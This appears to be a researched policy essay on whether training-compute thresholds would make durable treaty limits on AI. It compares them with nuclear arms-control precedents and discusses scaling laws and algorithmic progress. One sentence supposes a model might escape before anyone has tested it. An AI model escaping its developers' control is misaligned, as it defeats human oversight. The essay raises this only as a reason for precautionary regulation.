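# Whether training-compute thresholds would make durable or fragile treaty limits

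## What compute thresholds are and what it means for a treaty number to last

A compute threshold is the amount of computation used to train an AI model at which a legal rule begins to apply. Developers must report, test or accept oversight above the threshold, and some proposals would ban training above it altogether. The European Union, California and New York have enacted such thresholds, and the US federal government had one from October 2023 to January 2025. People who want an international agreement on advanced AI have since used the idea in draft treaties. The choice of number matters more in a treaty because changing it generally requires the agreement of other governments, whereas a legislature can change its own threshold by vote.

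### What the number counts

Current AI models are large collections of numbers called parameters. Training repeatedly exposes a model to data and adjusts its parameters to improve its outputs. A floating-point operation, or FLOP, is a single step of the arithmetic this requires, such as multiplying two numbers with decimal points. A model's training compute is the total number of these operations used to train it, though there is some disagreement about which operations to count.

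A training threshold applies to the total number of operations at the end of a run. People often confuse this total with a chip's speed, which engineers measure in operations per second (FLOP/s). *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, an article in *The George Washington Journal of Law & Technology*, compares compute to the distance a car has travelled; the chip's rating is then the car's speed. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate that one Nvidia A100, a chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 operations in a week. At that rate, roughly 1,000 such chips would take a full year to reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations, and 10,000 would take a year to reach California's threshold of 10^26. Real runs need more chips because chips in use rarely reach their rated speed.

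Whether a limit counts total operations or operations per second has legal consequences. The 2023 US order set one of each. The first applied to training runs, and the second applied to companies merely for possessing a computing cluster with enough capacity.

### Why regulators chose it

A regulator may want to look closely at the few models that could do large-scale harm and leave everyone else alone. Heim and Koessler argue, largely on practical grounds, that training compute is a better first filter for this than tests for dangerous abilities. Such tests need a finished model and take time and money, and a developer may be able to lower a benchmark score without making the model much weaker.

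One of these is timing. The largest training runs use tens of thousands of chips, so developers plan them in detail and can estimate the total compute before they start. The EU's AI Act relies on this. *Recital 112*, an explanatory passage of the Act reproduced by the law firm Hannes Snellman, has providers notify the authorities within two weeks of learning that a model will cross the threshold, on the grounds that they allocate compute upfront. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) estimate in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission with the same title as Heim and Koessler's paper, that a developer would typically know this one to three weeks before the final large run begins.

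In principle, outsiders can also check the figure. A company that rents out chips knows how many a customer used and for how long, so it can estimate the size of a training run without seeing the model's design or data. But Erben and colleagues think comprehensive verification is probably out of reach without further legal powers or international agreements.

Heim and Koessler estimate that a 10^25 run costs about $7 million and a 10^26 run about $70 million, counting only chip rental for the final run and assuming a fairly low rate. A high threshold therefore affects rich companies but not university groups and start-ups. This will only be true for a while, because the amount of computation a dollar buys on machine-learning chips has been doubling about every two years.

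Compute thresholds are useful only if compute is related to what a model can do. Researchers have found regular relationships, known as scaling laws, in which a model's prediction error falls as training compute increases. Models with smaller errors tend to be more capable, and more capable models tend to have more potential for harm. Each of these relationships is only approximate, and Heim and Koessler, who favour compute thresholds, still call compute "a very crude proxy for risk".

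Some people think the whole approach is a mistake. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) published a proposal to regulate the large companies that build frontier models, the most capable models of their time, instead of the models themselves. The proposal warns that criteria such as compute may quickly go out of date, and that even a regulator with the power to update them may find it difficult to do so. It cites financial services and insurance, where American regulators already supervise firms because the risky products change so fast.

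### The thresholds now in law

The EU's threshold has the strongest enforcement powers behind it. The AI Act, adopted in 2024, places special duties on providers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk". The law presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities", and so belongs in this class, if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP (AI Act Service Desk, *Article 51*, paragraph 2, official text as of 27 July 2026). The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The Commission can also place a model in this class by its own decision, whatever its training compute.

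These duties began to apply in August 2025. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, reports that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce them by evaluating models, restricting access to them and fining providers up to 3% of global turnover. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) amended dozens of the Act's provisions in July 2026 but did not change the 10^25 figure.

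The American federal threshold came first, in President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 30 October 2023. The order covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers had to notify the government, report how they protected the models' weights (the trained parameters) and share the results of adversarial safety tests. President Trump revoked the order when he took office in January 2025.

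California then wrote the same number into a statute, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025. The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, including those used in later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). It requires developers to publish transparency reports and to report critical safety incidents. It places heavier duties, including publishing a safety framework, only on "large" developers, which Davis Wright Tremaine's *California enacts AI frontier model disclosure law* (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The law therefore uses compute to identify models and revenue to identify companies,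 which partly matches the Carnegie proposal.

Other states have followed. New York's RAISE Act originally added a floor of $100 million in compute cost, but according to the Center for Data Innovation, the state's March 2026 amendments replaced it with California's language. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, and a bipartisan draft in the US House would add a federal definition. California may go further. *Newsom pitches California AI rules as US template* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that on 18 November 2026 Newsom proposed mandatory third-party oversight, baseline safety standards, an emergency power to shut AI systems down and a cap on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better versions of themselves.

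All of these are domestic or EU rules. No treaty contains a compute threshold, including the Council of Europe's framework convention on AI, which opened for signature in 2024 and sets out principles on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. In late November 2026 the EU was still seeking support for a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations, according to a press report summarised in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). The AI Act comes closest to a treaty limit because one threshold applies across 27 states. But those states also share a legislature, a court and a Commission that can revise the threshold, and the parties to an AI treaty would have to create any equivalent from scratch.

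### Triggers and caps

Every compute threshold now in force is a trigger, meaning that a developer who crosses it takes on duties but may continue training. A cap is a threshold above which training is forbidden. So far caps exist only in proposals, one of which would set the cap at 10^24 FLOP, a tenth of the EU's trigger.

Triggers and caps differ mainly in what happens when they are set at the wrong level. If a trigger is too low, the developer of a harmless model has to write some reports and run some tests. If it is too high, it may miss a dangerous model, though a regulator with another way to bring models under the rules, like the Commission's power to classify them by decision, can still cover that model. A cap that is too low bans a harmless and perhaps very useful model, while one that is too high leaves a dangerous model legal and lets its developer cite the treaty in its defence.

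Heim and Koessler propose a general rule that the cruder the measure, the less burdensome and less final the requirement based on it should be. They give precedents from other fields. The EU's Digital Services Act uses a count of 45 million monthly users to determine which online platforms must assess their systemic risks. The US Environmental Protection Agency checks whether the concentration of a contaminant exceeds a set level before it carries out a fuller ecological risk assessment. In both cases, crossing the threshold leads to a closer assessment, and what happens next depends on the findings. By this rule, compute is a reasonable basis for a trigger but a doubtful one for a cap, because a prohibition is about as final as a requirement can be.

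But the rule does not address the concern that training itself could be catastrophic, because a model might escape or be stolen before anyone has tested it. Someone with that concern would prefer a crude limit set before training to a precise one that comes too late. Heim and Koessler allow for this to a small extent. They accept that compute alone can justify some precautionary measures, provided the developer may drop them if they turn out to be unnecessary. A treaty cap can't be dropped in this way unless its drafters provide for it, and a developer who obeys the cap never builds the model whose tests might have shown that the precaution was unnecessary.

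### Following the frontier or marking a danger

A threshold can also stand for two different things, and laws do not always make clear which is meant. The European Commission's official Q&A, *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), explains that a model belongs in the systemic-risk class if it is among the most advanced "at that point in time" or has an equivalent impact, and that the 10^25 figure is meant to capture the most advanced models. On this reading, the threshold identifies the leading group of models, whatever they can do, and moves with the frontier. Erben and colleagues recommend using thresholds this way, to identify the top 10 to 20 models. They suggested raising the EU's number to 10^26 because 10^25 would include too many models, among them older ones that probably pose no systemic risk.

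The alternative is a number that marks a fixed level of danger, such as the point at which a model could give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon. How many models exceed that number then doesn't matter. A cap almost has to be based on danger in this way, since few people would ban a model merely for being among the best.

A threshold that is never updated gradually stops serving either purpose, and the two purposes require opposite changes. Training compute for notable models has grown about fourfold a year since 2010. If that continues, the frontier will be 16 times today's level in two years and 64 times in three, so a threshold meant to follow it must keep rising. Algorithmic efficiency is also improving, meaning that better methods and data let developers reach a given level of ability with less compute. A threshold meant to mark a fixed danger must therefore keep falling,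 unless society gets better at coping with that danger.

The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a finding that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk, and that the state may then need another law. A state can pass one fairly easily, but treaty parties could find it much harder to make a similar change.

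### What it means for a limit to last

"Durable" can mean several things when applied to a legal limit, so it helps to use three separate tests: force, observance and separation. A limit passes the first if it remains legally binding and the parties have neither withdrawn from it nor replaced it. It passes the second if the parties keep to it, and the third if it still divides what it was meant to divide, such as the dangerous from the harmless or the leading models from the rest.

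A treaty limit can pass the tests of force and observance and still fail the test of separation. Suppose two countries share a lake whose trout are running low. They sign a treaty banning fishing boats longer than ten metres, because a ten-metre boat lands at most 200 kilograms a day and the stock can bear that. Twenty years later the treaty is still in force, and inspectors, who measure every hull, have never found one over the limit. But fishermen have bought sonar and better nets, a ten-metre boat now lands a tonne a day, and the trout are gone. The limit failed because a boat's length was no longer a good guide to how much it could catch.

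A treaty limit can also become needlessly strict. If the two countries had built a hatchery and restocked the lake every spring, fifteen-metre boats might have become harmless, but the treaty would still have banned them. In either case, an observer who looked only at ratifications and inspection records would call the treaty a success.

The existing compute thresholds already give different results on the three tests. The US order failed the test of force in less than fifteen months. It fell with many others when a new president took office, so its failure is little evidence about the 10^26 threshold and more about executive orders. The EU threshold has passed the test of force so far, since the 2026 amendments left it unchanged. It is too early to judge observance, because the Commission has had its enforcement powers only since August 2026. An open letter to EU leaders, summarised by Uuk,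 criticises the most demanding duties for resting on providers' own declarations. It calls for the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, including those about compute.

The EU's threshold looks weakest on separation. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, April 2026) reported that tens of models were likely to pass 10^25 within months, and that the Commission had not committed to an update although experts and EU governments had urged one. Whether this means the threshold has failed on separation depends on its purpose. Having so many models above it is a serious problem if it is meant to pick out a small leading group, but a much smaller one if it is meant to mark a danger and those models really are dangerous.

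### Three features that may help a limit last

Lasting treaty limits seem to share three features. The quantity the treaty measures keeps a stable link to the danger. The treaty has clear counting rules, which set out what counts towards the limit and how. And the parties can revise the number without renegotiating the whole agreement. These features come from a small, non-random set of well-known agreements, so they are best treated as hypotheses to test on compute.

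Scholarship on treaty design supports them to different degrees. For counting rules, the best-known argument comes from a 1993 article by Abram Chayes and Antonia Handler Chayes. *On Compliance* disputes the view that states break treaties mostly through calculated cheating. It attributes much noncompliance to ambiguous language, states' lack of capacity to do what they promised, and the time that social and economic change takes. If this is right, even parties who mean to keep a limit will end up in disputes over it if its counting rules are vague. Critics have replied that compliance looks good mainly because states tend to sign treaties that require little of them, and a cap on frontier training would require a great deal.

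The case for easy revision draws on the work of the political scientist Barbara Koremenos. In her 2001 article *Loosening the Ties that Bind*, she argued that states unsure of how an agreement will turn out can sign for a limited term, learn from experience and then renegotiate. Her example was the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, whose parties agreed in 1968 to an initial term of 25 years after entry into force and extended it indefinitely in 1995. For her later book *The Continent of International Law*, she examined a random sample of more than 200 agreements, which is stronger evidence than a handful of famous cases. She found that their flexibility provisions tend to fit the problems the states faced, including uncertainty. But Koremenos was explaining which provisions states choose, and a provision that suits its signatories may still fail to keep a compute threshold meaningful once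 the technology has changed.

This literature offers less direct support for the requirement of a stable link between compute and danger, and the argument for it is mostly logical. A limit can pass the test of separation only if the measured quantity keeps tracking the danger, or if someone corrects the number when it no longer does. The weaker the link between compute and danger, the more a treaty would depend on its revision procedure.

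## Whether the measured quantity keeps a stable link to the danger

The fishing limit in the lake example failed even though the length of a metre had not changed. A treaty number therefore needs more than a stable unit, which lets inspectors who measure the same thing in different years and places get the same answer. It also needs a stable meaning, so that the answer continues to represent about the same amount of danger.

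Nuclear weapons policy offers three well-documented cases: the 1974 limit on the size of underground tests, the line between low- and highly-enriched uranium, and the 1972 freeze on missile launchers. In each case, the link between the measured quantity and the danger changed even though the unit stayed the same. The reasons differed, and they matter for compute thresholds.

### The 150-kiloton limit on tests

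The Threshold Test Ban Treaty, which Richard Nixon and Leonid Brezhnev signed in Moscow on 3 July 1974, bans the United States and the Soviet Union from conducting underground nuclear weapons tests with yields above 150 kilotons. Yield is the energy an explosion releases, and a kiloton is a fixed amount of energy, roughly that of a thousand tonnes of TNT. The limit is about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb.

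Nobody seems to have derived the Threshold Test Ban Treaty's 150-kiloton limit from a level of danger. Roland Timerbaev (2007), a Soviet negotiator, recalls in *On the "Threshold" Test Ban Treaties of 1974–76* that the delegations left the figure blank in the draft for the two leaders to fill in. Van der Vink and Paine (1993) describe how the figure was chosen in *The Politics of Verification*. The head of the US arms control agency had recommended 75 kilotons. Nixon proposed 100 in Moscow, but Henry Kissinger raised the offer to 150 after learning overnight that the Secretary of Defense would accept nothing lower. Seismic stations outside the Soviet Union could have monitored any of these limits. Van der Vink and Paine think Washington most likely preferred 150 because it barely affected the American weapons programme. It also removed a possible Soviet advantage, since large tests in Nevada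 damaged buildings in Las Vegas, while the Soviet Union could test on an Arctic island.

The kiloton was a stable unit, but at first neither government could measure the other's kilotons directly. Each had to infer them from seismic waves, using a relation of this form:

M = A + B log₁₀ q + bias correction

Here M is the seismic magnitude, which seismologists calculate from the size of the waves reaching distant stations, and q is the yield in kilotons. A and B are constants fitted to past explosions of known yield. The bias correction allows for the geology under the test site. The US government kept its values of A and B secret, but B is about 0.8 for explosions in hard rock. Doubling the yield therefore adds only about 0.24 to the magnitude, and an error of 0.1 in the magnitude produces an error of about a third in the yield.

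The bias correction caused most of the trouble. American seismologists had fitted their constants to tests in Nevada and French tests in the Sahara, where hot rock in the upper mantle weakens seismic waves. Evernden and Marsh (1987) explained in *Physics Today* that enough American yields were public to fix the relationship between signal and yield for Nevada, but that the rock under the Soviet sites was different. A bomb in Kazakhstan produces a stronger signal than an identical bomb in Nevada. The Americans had known about this kind of error since 1965, when they exploded an 80-kiloton device on an Alaskan island and the Nevada formula gave its yield as 300 kilotons. At that ratio, a legal 150-kiloton test would have appeared to exceed 560 kilotons.

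In the 1980s the US government accused the Soviet Union of "likely" violations of the 150-kiloton limit. The dispute was only about the size of the tests, because explosions this large are easy to detect. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised Congress on technical questions, reported in 1988 that stations outside the Soviet Union and other intelligence could monitor any test above 10 kilotons with high confidence. Van der Vink and Paine report that, even after correction for the best estimate of the bias, a few Soviet tests appeared to exceed 150 kilotons, but by no more than the random scatter expected if all the tests had been legal. Otto Nuttli (1988) used a different seismic wave, assuming that its relation to yield is the same on every continent, and estimated the largest test at the Soviet Arctic site since April 1976 at 145 kilotons.

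The treaty's original protocol required each side to give the other the yields of two tests at each of its sites, which would have helped to settle the bias. But that exchange was due only on ratification, and some senators would not ratify because they doubted that anyone could measure Soviet yields well enough. Talks on new verification rules began in November 1987, according to the treaty history kept by the Federation of American Scientists. In 1988, each government let the other measure one of its explosions from close by, in the Joint Verification Experiments. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits the success of these experiments with bringing about ratification.

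The new protocol of June 1990 gave each side the right to make such measurements at the other's test site whenever the planned yield exceeded 50 kilotons. The method, called hydrodynamic, tracks the shock wave spreading through the rock near the bomb and doesn't depend on what lies under the continent. The treaty entered into force in December 1990. Van der Vink and Paine argue that American disagreement over whether to limit testing at all contributed more to the long delay than seismology did. They plainly favoured a complete ban, but the Soviet record they describe supports their argument.

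By then the limit meant much less than it had in 1974. The two governments had postponed its start until April 1976, and in the meantime they tested the large warheads they wanted. The American tests had yields two to seven times the limit. A 1976 White House document, *Treaties on the Limitation of Underground Nuclear Weapon Tests*, still presented the limit as ruling out tests of weapons larger than a fraction of a megaton. Designers later learned to predict how a large weapon would behave from smaller tests, and missiles became more accurate. Halving the distance by which a warhead misses a hardened target increases the damage about as much as multiplying its yield by eight.

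The two countries carried out roughly 500 underground explosions between the effective date and ratification, and said they were keeping to the limit. The limit was observed well even before ratification but did a poor job of separating dangerous activity from harmless activity, and I suspect the two are related.

 A limit that costs its parties little is easy to keep.

### The 20% line for uranium

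Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains the chain reaction in most reactors and in uranium bombs. Enrichment raises that share. Ordinary power reactors use fuel enriched to 3% to 5%, while weapon-grade uranium is typically above 90%. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects civilian nuclear material, classes uranium below 20% as low-enriched and uranium at 20% or more as highly enriched. Material at or above 20% faces tighter inspection and security but is not illegal in itself.

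The physical link between enrichment and danger is about as stable as such a link can be. A critical mass is the smallest amount of material that can sustain a chain reaction. For a uranium sphere inside a shell that reflects neutrons, Glaser and von Hippel (2002), in *On the Importance of Ending the Use of HEU*, calculated critical masses of about 15 kg at 93% enrichment, 41 kg at 50% and 220 kg at 19.75%. Dilution explains only part of this increase. The uranium-235 in the sphere also rises, from about 14 kg to 43 kg, because the extra uranium-238 hinders the chain reaction. Research will not change these figures, because they follow from nuclear cross-sections, which express how likely a nearby neutron is to split a nucleus or be absorbed by it.

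But the curve is smooth, with no jump at 20%. That figure came from a 1954 memorandum, which Brown and Glaser (2016) examine in *On the Origins and Significance of the Limit Demarcating Low-Enriched Uranium*. The Eisenhower administration wanted to export research reactors with fuel "of less than weapons grade", but no official had defined weapons grade. Lawrence Hafstad, who ran reactor development at the US Atomic Energy Commission, judged uranium enriched up to 10% safe in any quantity. He judged uranium enriched to between 10% and 20% safe only if no country held more than a certain amount, about 31 kg at 20%. Allowing the higher enrichment kept the reactors cheap and useful, and the quantity limit was meant to offset the added risk.

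The limit on quantity did not last. A single reactor of a popular type could hold 20 to 30 kg of such fuel, so a country with two would soon have broken it. In 1958 the United States dropped the 20% limit as well and began exporting weapon-grade uranium, almost 18 tons of it by 1978. It then started a programme to move research reactors back to fuel below 20%, but nobody revived Hafstad's limit on quantity. The familiar account, in which the 20% limit has stood since 1954, omits both the limit on quantity and the twenty years in which the United States ignored the 20% limit.

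The line has lasted since then, partly because it is a reasonable compromise. Lower enrichment makes fresh fuel less useful for a bomb but leaves more uranium-238 to turn into plutonium as the reactor runs. Glaser (2006), in *On the Proliferation Potential of Uranium Fuel for Research Reactors*, weighed these two risks and found that a level just under 20% still looked sensible for research reactors.

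The line is also hard to change. It appears in US Energy Department orders, nuclear regulations and IAEA agreements, according to a report from Oak Ridge National Laboratory. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) describes a similar difficulty with the amounts of material the agency uses to plan its inspections. Lowering the figure for plutonium from 8 kg to 4 kg would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is short of money, so any such change becomes a political fight among its members.

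In *The weapons potential of high-assay low-enriched uranium* (*Science*, June 2024), Kemp, Lyman and colleagues argued that the 20% enrichment line is too high. High-assay low-enriched uranium (HALEU) is enriched to between 10% and 20%. They estimate that uranium above about 12% could make a practical weapon, and that several hundred kilograms to a tonne of it at 19.75% could produce an explosion like the one at Hiroshima. They want the weapons laboratories to conduct a new review, which they expect to support a limit of 10% to 12%.

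Their historical argument does not depend on that estimate. Regulators could tolerate HALEU while research reactors held small amounts of it, but many new power reactors would need far more, from hundreds of kilograms to tens of tonnes according to Lyman (2025), *Development of a Category I Quantity for High-Assay Low-Enriched Uranium*. Kemp and colleagues add that software useful for designing weapons has spread around the world, so controlling the material has become a more important barrier.

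Cosgrove and Read (2024), in *On the practicalities of producing a nuclear weapon using high-assay low-enriched uranium*, reply that the estimate rests on a simple formula meant for much more highly enriched uranium. In HALEU the chain reaction grows more slowly, so the bomb might blow itself apart before releasing much energy. They note that the same formula predicts a large explosion from ten tonnes of 6% uranium. Both sides cite J. Carson Mark, a former head of weapons design at Los Alamos, who told Congress in 1984 that one could imagine a weapon at 10% enrichment on paper. Cosgrove and Read add that Mark went on to call the penalties "quite tremendous". They also warn that a lower enrichment limit would make some fast reactors impossible, or push their designers towards plutonium, which may be worse.

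The American Nuclear Society (2024), a professional body, objected in an open letter that research reactors had used HALEU for more than 60 years without any sign of diversion, and that the United States should not change an international threshold alone. Those reactors used small quantities, which weakens the first point. The US agency responsible for nuclear weapons took a middle position. Its head, Jill Hruby (2025), wrote that reactor type, fuel quantity and fuel form matter as well as enrichment, and that the agency was planning to commission a National Academies study.

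Outsiders can't settle how hard such a weapon would be to build, because the best evidence is secret. But Kemp and colleagues seem right that the 20% line once relied on nobody having much of the material, which the line did not measure. That assumption is now failing, but the line has not moved. World Nuclear News' *Antares, Centrus sign multi-year HALEU contract* (2026) reports a September deal to deliver the material to a reactor developer by the end of the decade.

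### The 1972 freeze on missile launchers

Nixon and Brezhnev signed the Interim Agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) on 26 May 1972. It froze the number of launchers for long-range ballistic missiles for five years. A launcher is a silo or a submarine tube that holds one missile. Satellites could photograph silos and submarines, so each government could count the other's launchers without sending inspectors.

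By American estimates, the United States had 1,054 land-based launchers and the Soviet Union had 1,618, including those under construction. A protocol capped submarine launchers at 710 for the United States and 950 for the Soviet Union, and each country could reach its cap only by retiring older launchers. The agreement did not limit the number of warheads per missile, and Article IV allowed "modernization and replacement" of the missiles.

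Engineers had already found a way to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a different target. The United States began deploying these missiles in 1970, two years before the freeze. By the late 1970s it had fitted 550 land-based missiles with three warheads each and 496 submarine missiles with about ten each. Older submarine missiles carried three warheads that all fell on a single target, so each set of three is counted here as one warhead. The effect on the US missile force was roughly as follows.

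| US missiles | Launchers, both dates | Warheads, early 1970 | Warheads, late 1970s |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Land-based | 1,054 | 1,054 | about 2,150 |
| Submarine | 656 | 656 | about 5,120 |
| Total | 1,710 | 1,710 | about 7,270 |

The Soviet Union followed from the mid-1970s with larger missiles. By the mid-1980s, 818 of its land-based launchers could carry about 5,800 warheads.

The change also affected the incentive to strike first. If every missile has one warhead, an attacker uses up at least one missile for each enemy missile it destroys, so it gains no advantage. A missile with ten accurate warheads can threaten five silos with two warheads each. Each launcher is then more dangerous and more tempting to attack, even though the number of launchers is the same. Kissinger told reporters in December 1974 that he wished he had thought through the consequences of such missiles more carefully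 in 1969 and 1970.

The freeze itself proved durable. It expired in October 1977, but both governments said they would keep respecting it, and the United States did not renounce the SALT limits until 1986. Later agreements limited warheads as well as launchers.

The negotiators had discussed a ban on multiple warheads in 1970 but failed to agree, partly because a satellite cannot see how many warheads are inside a missile. They limited what they could count instead. Regulators who choose training compute are making a similar trade-off. Heim and Koessler acknowledge that direct estimates of risk, tests of capability and "effective compute", which adjusts the raw number for better algorithms, would all track risk more closely but are much harder to measure.

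### From operations to prediction error

A floating-point operation is a well-defined unit that stays the same from year to year, though lawyers may dispute which operations count toward the total. Its link to danger is less direct than that of a launcher or a kilogram of uranium, because training compute affects a model's prediction error, which in turn affects its capabilities, and the danger depends on those capabilities.

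The best-understood part is the link from compute to error, which researchers describe with scaling laws. A language model learns by predicting the next piece of a text, and its error, or loss, measures how badly it does this on average. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes and fitted this equation to the results:

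L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, N is the number of parameters and D is the amount of training text in tokens (word fragments). E is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became, because text is never fully predictable. The other letters are constants the researchers estimated, with α about 0.34 and β about 0.28. As a rule of thumb, training compute is about 6 × N × D.

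With their constants and the best split between parameters and data, the equation predicts a loss of about 1.91 at 10^24 FLOP, 1.85 at 10^25 and 1.80 at 10^26. Each tenfold increase in compute cuts the part of the loss above E by about 30%. The curve is smooth, like the one for uranium, so it gives no reason to draw a legal line at any particular power of ten.

The curve for compute, unlike the one for uranium, holds only for a particular way of training on a particular kind of data. In the same study, Hoffmann and colleagues trained a model called Chinchilla with about the same compute that DeepMind had earlier used for Gopher. Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, while Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Chinchilla scored 67.5% on a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, more than seven points above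 Gopher. The only important difference was that the researchers had found a better way to divide the compute between parameters and data. Under a compute threshold, both models would count as roughly 5 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP.

Even the constants are open to dispute. When Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at the research group Epoch AI tried to replicate part of the study in 2024 using reconstructed data, they got noticeably different values for them. This does not undermine the general pattern, which other researchers have found with other models, but the constants are known much less precisely than a nuclear cross-section.

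### From prediction error to danger

The link from error to capability is weaker. Loss is the model's average error over a huge amount of text, most of it unrelated to anything dangerous. A small improvement in that average could come with a large improvement in chemistry or hacking, or with none.

Some abilities also seem to appear suddenly. In 2022, Jason Wei and colleagues reported tasks on which models did no better than chance until they reached a certain scale, and then improved sharply. Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that many of these jumps come from scoring a task as all or nothing, and that a finer score often shows steady progress. Suppose a model must get all ten steps of a task right. If it succeeds at each step 80% of the time, it will complete the task in about 11% of its attempts. At 90% per step it will complete 35%, and at 95% about 60%.

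Schaeffer and colleagues may well be right about the measurements, but their explanation only partly reassures a regulator. Many harmful projects are all or nothing. For example, a cyberattack that fails at the ninth of ten steps does not do nine tenths of the damage. A forecaster would need to know the success rate at each step, which can't be read from compute or average loss.

Training after the main run further weakens the link between compute and danger. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that it can improve a model as much as 5 to 20 times more training compute would. When they wrote, fine-tuning usually took about 1% as many operations as the main run, and at most about 14%. On those figures, a model trained with just under 10^25 FLOP could be made to perform like one trained with 5 × 10^25 or more, while its official compute total hardly increased.

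The harm a capability can do also depends on who has access to it and how well others can defend themselves. Heim and Koessler accept that some models trained with a lot of compute pose little risk and that some trained with little compute pose considerable risk.

### Which case compute resembles most

Compute is most like the launcher. Both are easy to define and fairly easy for outsiders to count, but engineers can greatly increase what each unit delivers. The number of American launchers stayed the same between 1970 and the late 1970s, while the number of missile warheads more than quadrupled. A regulator who knows only a model's training compute could miss a similar increase in what that compute delivers.

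In partial defence of compute thresholds, Heim and Koessler describe better algorithms as gradual progress in the field, not a way of evading the rules, and expect the link between compute and risk to shift slowly. That is plausible for a trigger, because a developer who stays below it avoids only some reports and tests. But if a cap made larger training runs illegal, better methods would be one of the few legal ways to build a stronger model, and the best researchers would have a strong incentive to work on them. Similarly, multiple warheads predated the launcher freeze, but the freeze left them as an obvious way to keep expanding arsenals.

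Training compute is in some respects a less reliable measure of danger than launcher counts were. A missile can lift only so much weight, so an analyst in 1972 could have estimated the largest number of warheads that the permitted launchers might carry. Nobody knows how capable a model trained with 10^24 FLOP could be. Multiple warheads also required flight tests, which the other side could watch, whereas a better training method may leave no trace outside the company that found it. Once someone publishes the method, it helps every developer, including those in countries outside the treaty.

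Compute remains useful for ranking models trained at about the same time with similar methods, because more compute still generally improves a model. That ranking is enough for a trigger meant to identify the current leaders. A cap meant to mark a fixed level of danger has the much stronger requirement that a given amount of compute correspond to the same danger for years.

Uranium would be a better model for such a cap because it has a physically safe range. Below about 5% enrichment, no quantity of uranium will sustain an explosive chain reaction, and Hafstad could add a margin and call 10% safe. There may be some amount of compute too small to produce a dangerous model by any method, but there is no theory for working out that amount. Treaty drafters could set a very low cap to be cautious, but they would be guessing at the margin.

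The test ban suggests calibration as one way to repair a weak link. A scaling law fitted to one company's models may give wrong estimates for another's, much as the Nevada formula did for explosions in Kazakhstan. The superpowers solved their problem by letting each other measure explosions on site. Parties to an AI treaty could similarly let inspectors test the capabilities of models whose training compute is known, although developers would be reluctant to reveal the methods behind the results. Inspectors would also have to repeat the tests each time a developer found a better way to train its models, whereas the rock under Kazakhstan stayed the same after the Americans had measured it.

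## How better algorithms change what a fixed number stands for

How long a treaty's compute threshold corresponds to the same level of capability depends on how quickly developers learn to reach that level with less compute. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, though much of it probably comes from better training data. Published estimates of its rate range from less than twofold to about sixtyfold a year.

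### The arithmetic

Suppose a capability needs T₀ operations today, and better methods cut that requirement by a factor g every year. After t years the capability needs

T(t) = T₀ / g^t

The same factor, g, also determines a training run's effective compute, which is the number of operations the old methods would have needed to get the same result. A run that uses C operations after t years has an effective compute of C × g^t.

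The EU's negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, three years ago. If g is 3, algorithms have since become g^t = 27 times more efficient. A capability that took 10^25 operations with 2023 methods would now take about 3.7 × 10^23, and a run of 10^25 operations today would match one of about 2.7 × 10^26 with 2023 methods. A developer who stays just under the EU's threshold of 10^25 could therefore train a model that would have crossed even the American threshold of 10^26 if trained with 2023 methods.

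Some studies report a halving time instead of a yearly factor. If the requirement halves every h months, g equals 2^(12/h).

| Assumed rate | Fall over three years | A 2023 capability of 10^25 now needs | A 10^25 run is now worth, in 2023 terms |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Threefold a year | 27× | 3.7 × 10^23 | 2.7 × 10^26 |
| Halving every 8 months | 23× | 4.4 × 10^23 | 2.3 × 10^26 |
| Halving every 16 months | 4.8× | 2.1 × 10^24 | 4.8 × 10^25 |

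Treaty drafters may care more about how long a limit will hold. If a capability needs T₀ operations of training compute today, and better algorithms divide that requirement by g each year, the requirement will fall below a limit L after log(T₀/L) / log g years. Suppose a treaty caps training at 10^24 operations and a dangerous capability needs 10^25 when the treaty is signed. Developers could reach that capability legally after 2.1 years if the requirement falls threefold a year, after 4.4 years if it halves every 16 months, and after one year if it falls tenfold a year.

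### The first estimates

In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI measured how many operations it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson et al., 2025) reports that the number had fallen 44-fold by 2019, or by half about every 16 months. The measurement was fairly clean because the pictures and the required accuracy stayed the same. But it concerned image recognition, and the systems that worry treaty drafters are mostly built on language models.

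The standard estimate of algorithmic progress in language models, which policy papers usually quote as "threefold a year", comes from a 2024 study by Anson Ho and colleagues, several of them at Epoch AI. They fitted an equation to more than 200 published results from 2012 to 2023, relating each model's prediction error to its size, training data and date. They concluded that the compute needed to reach a given error had halved about every 8 months, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months.

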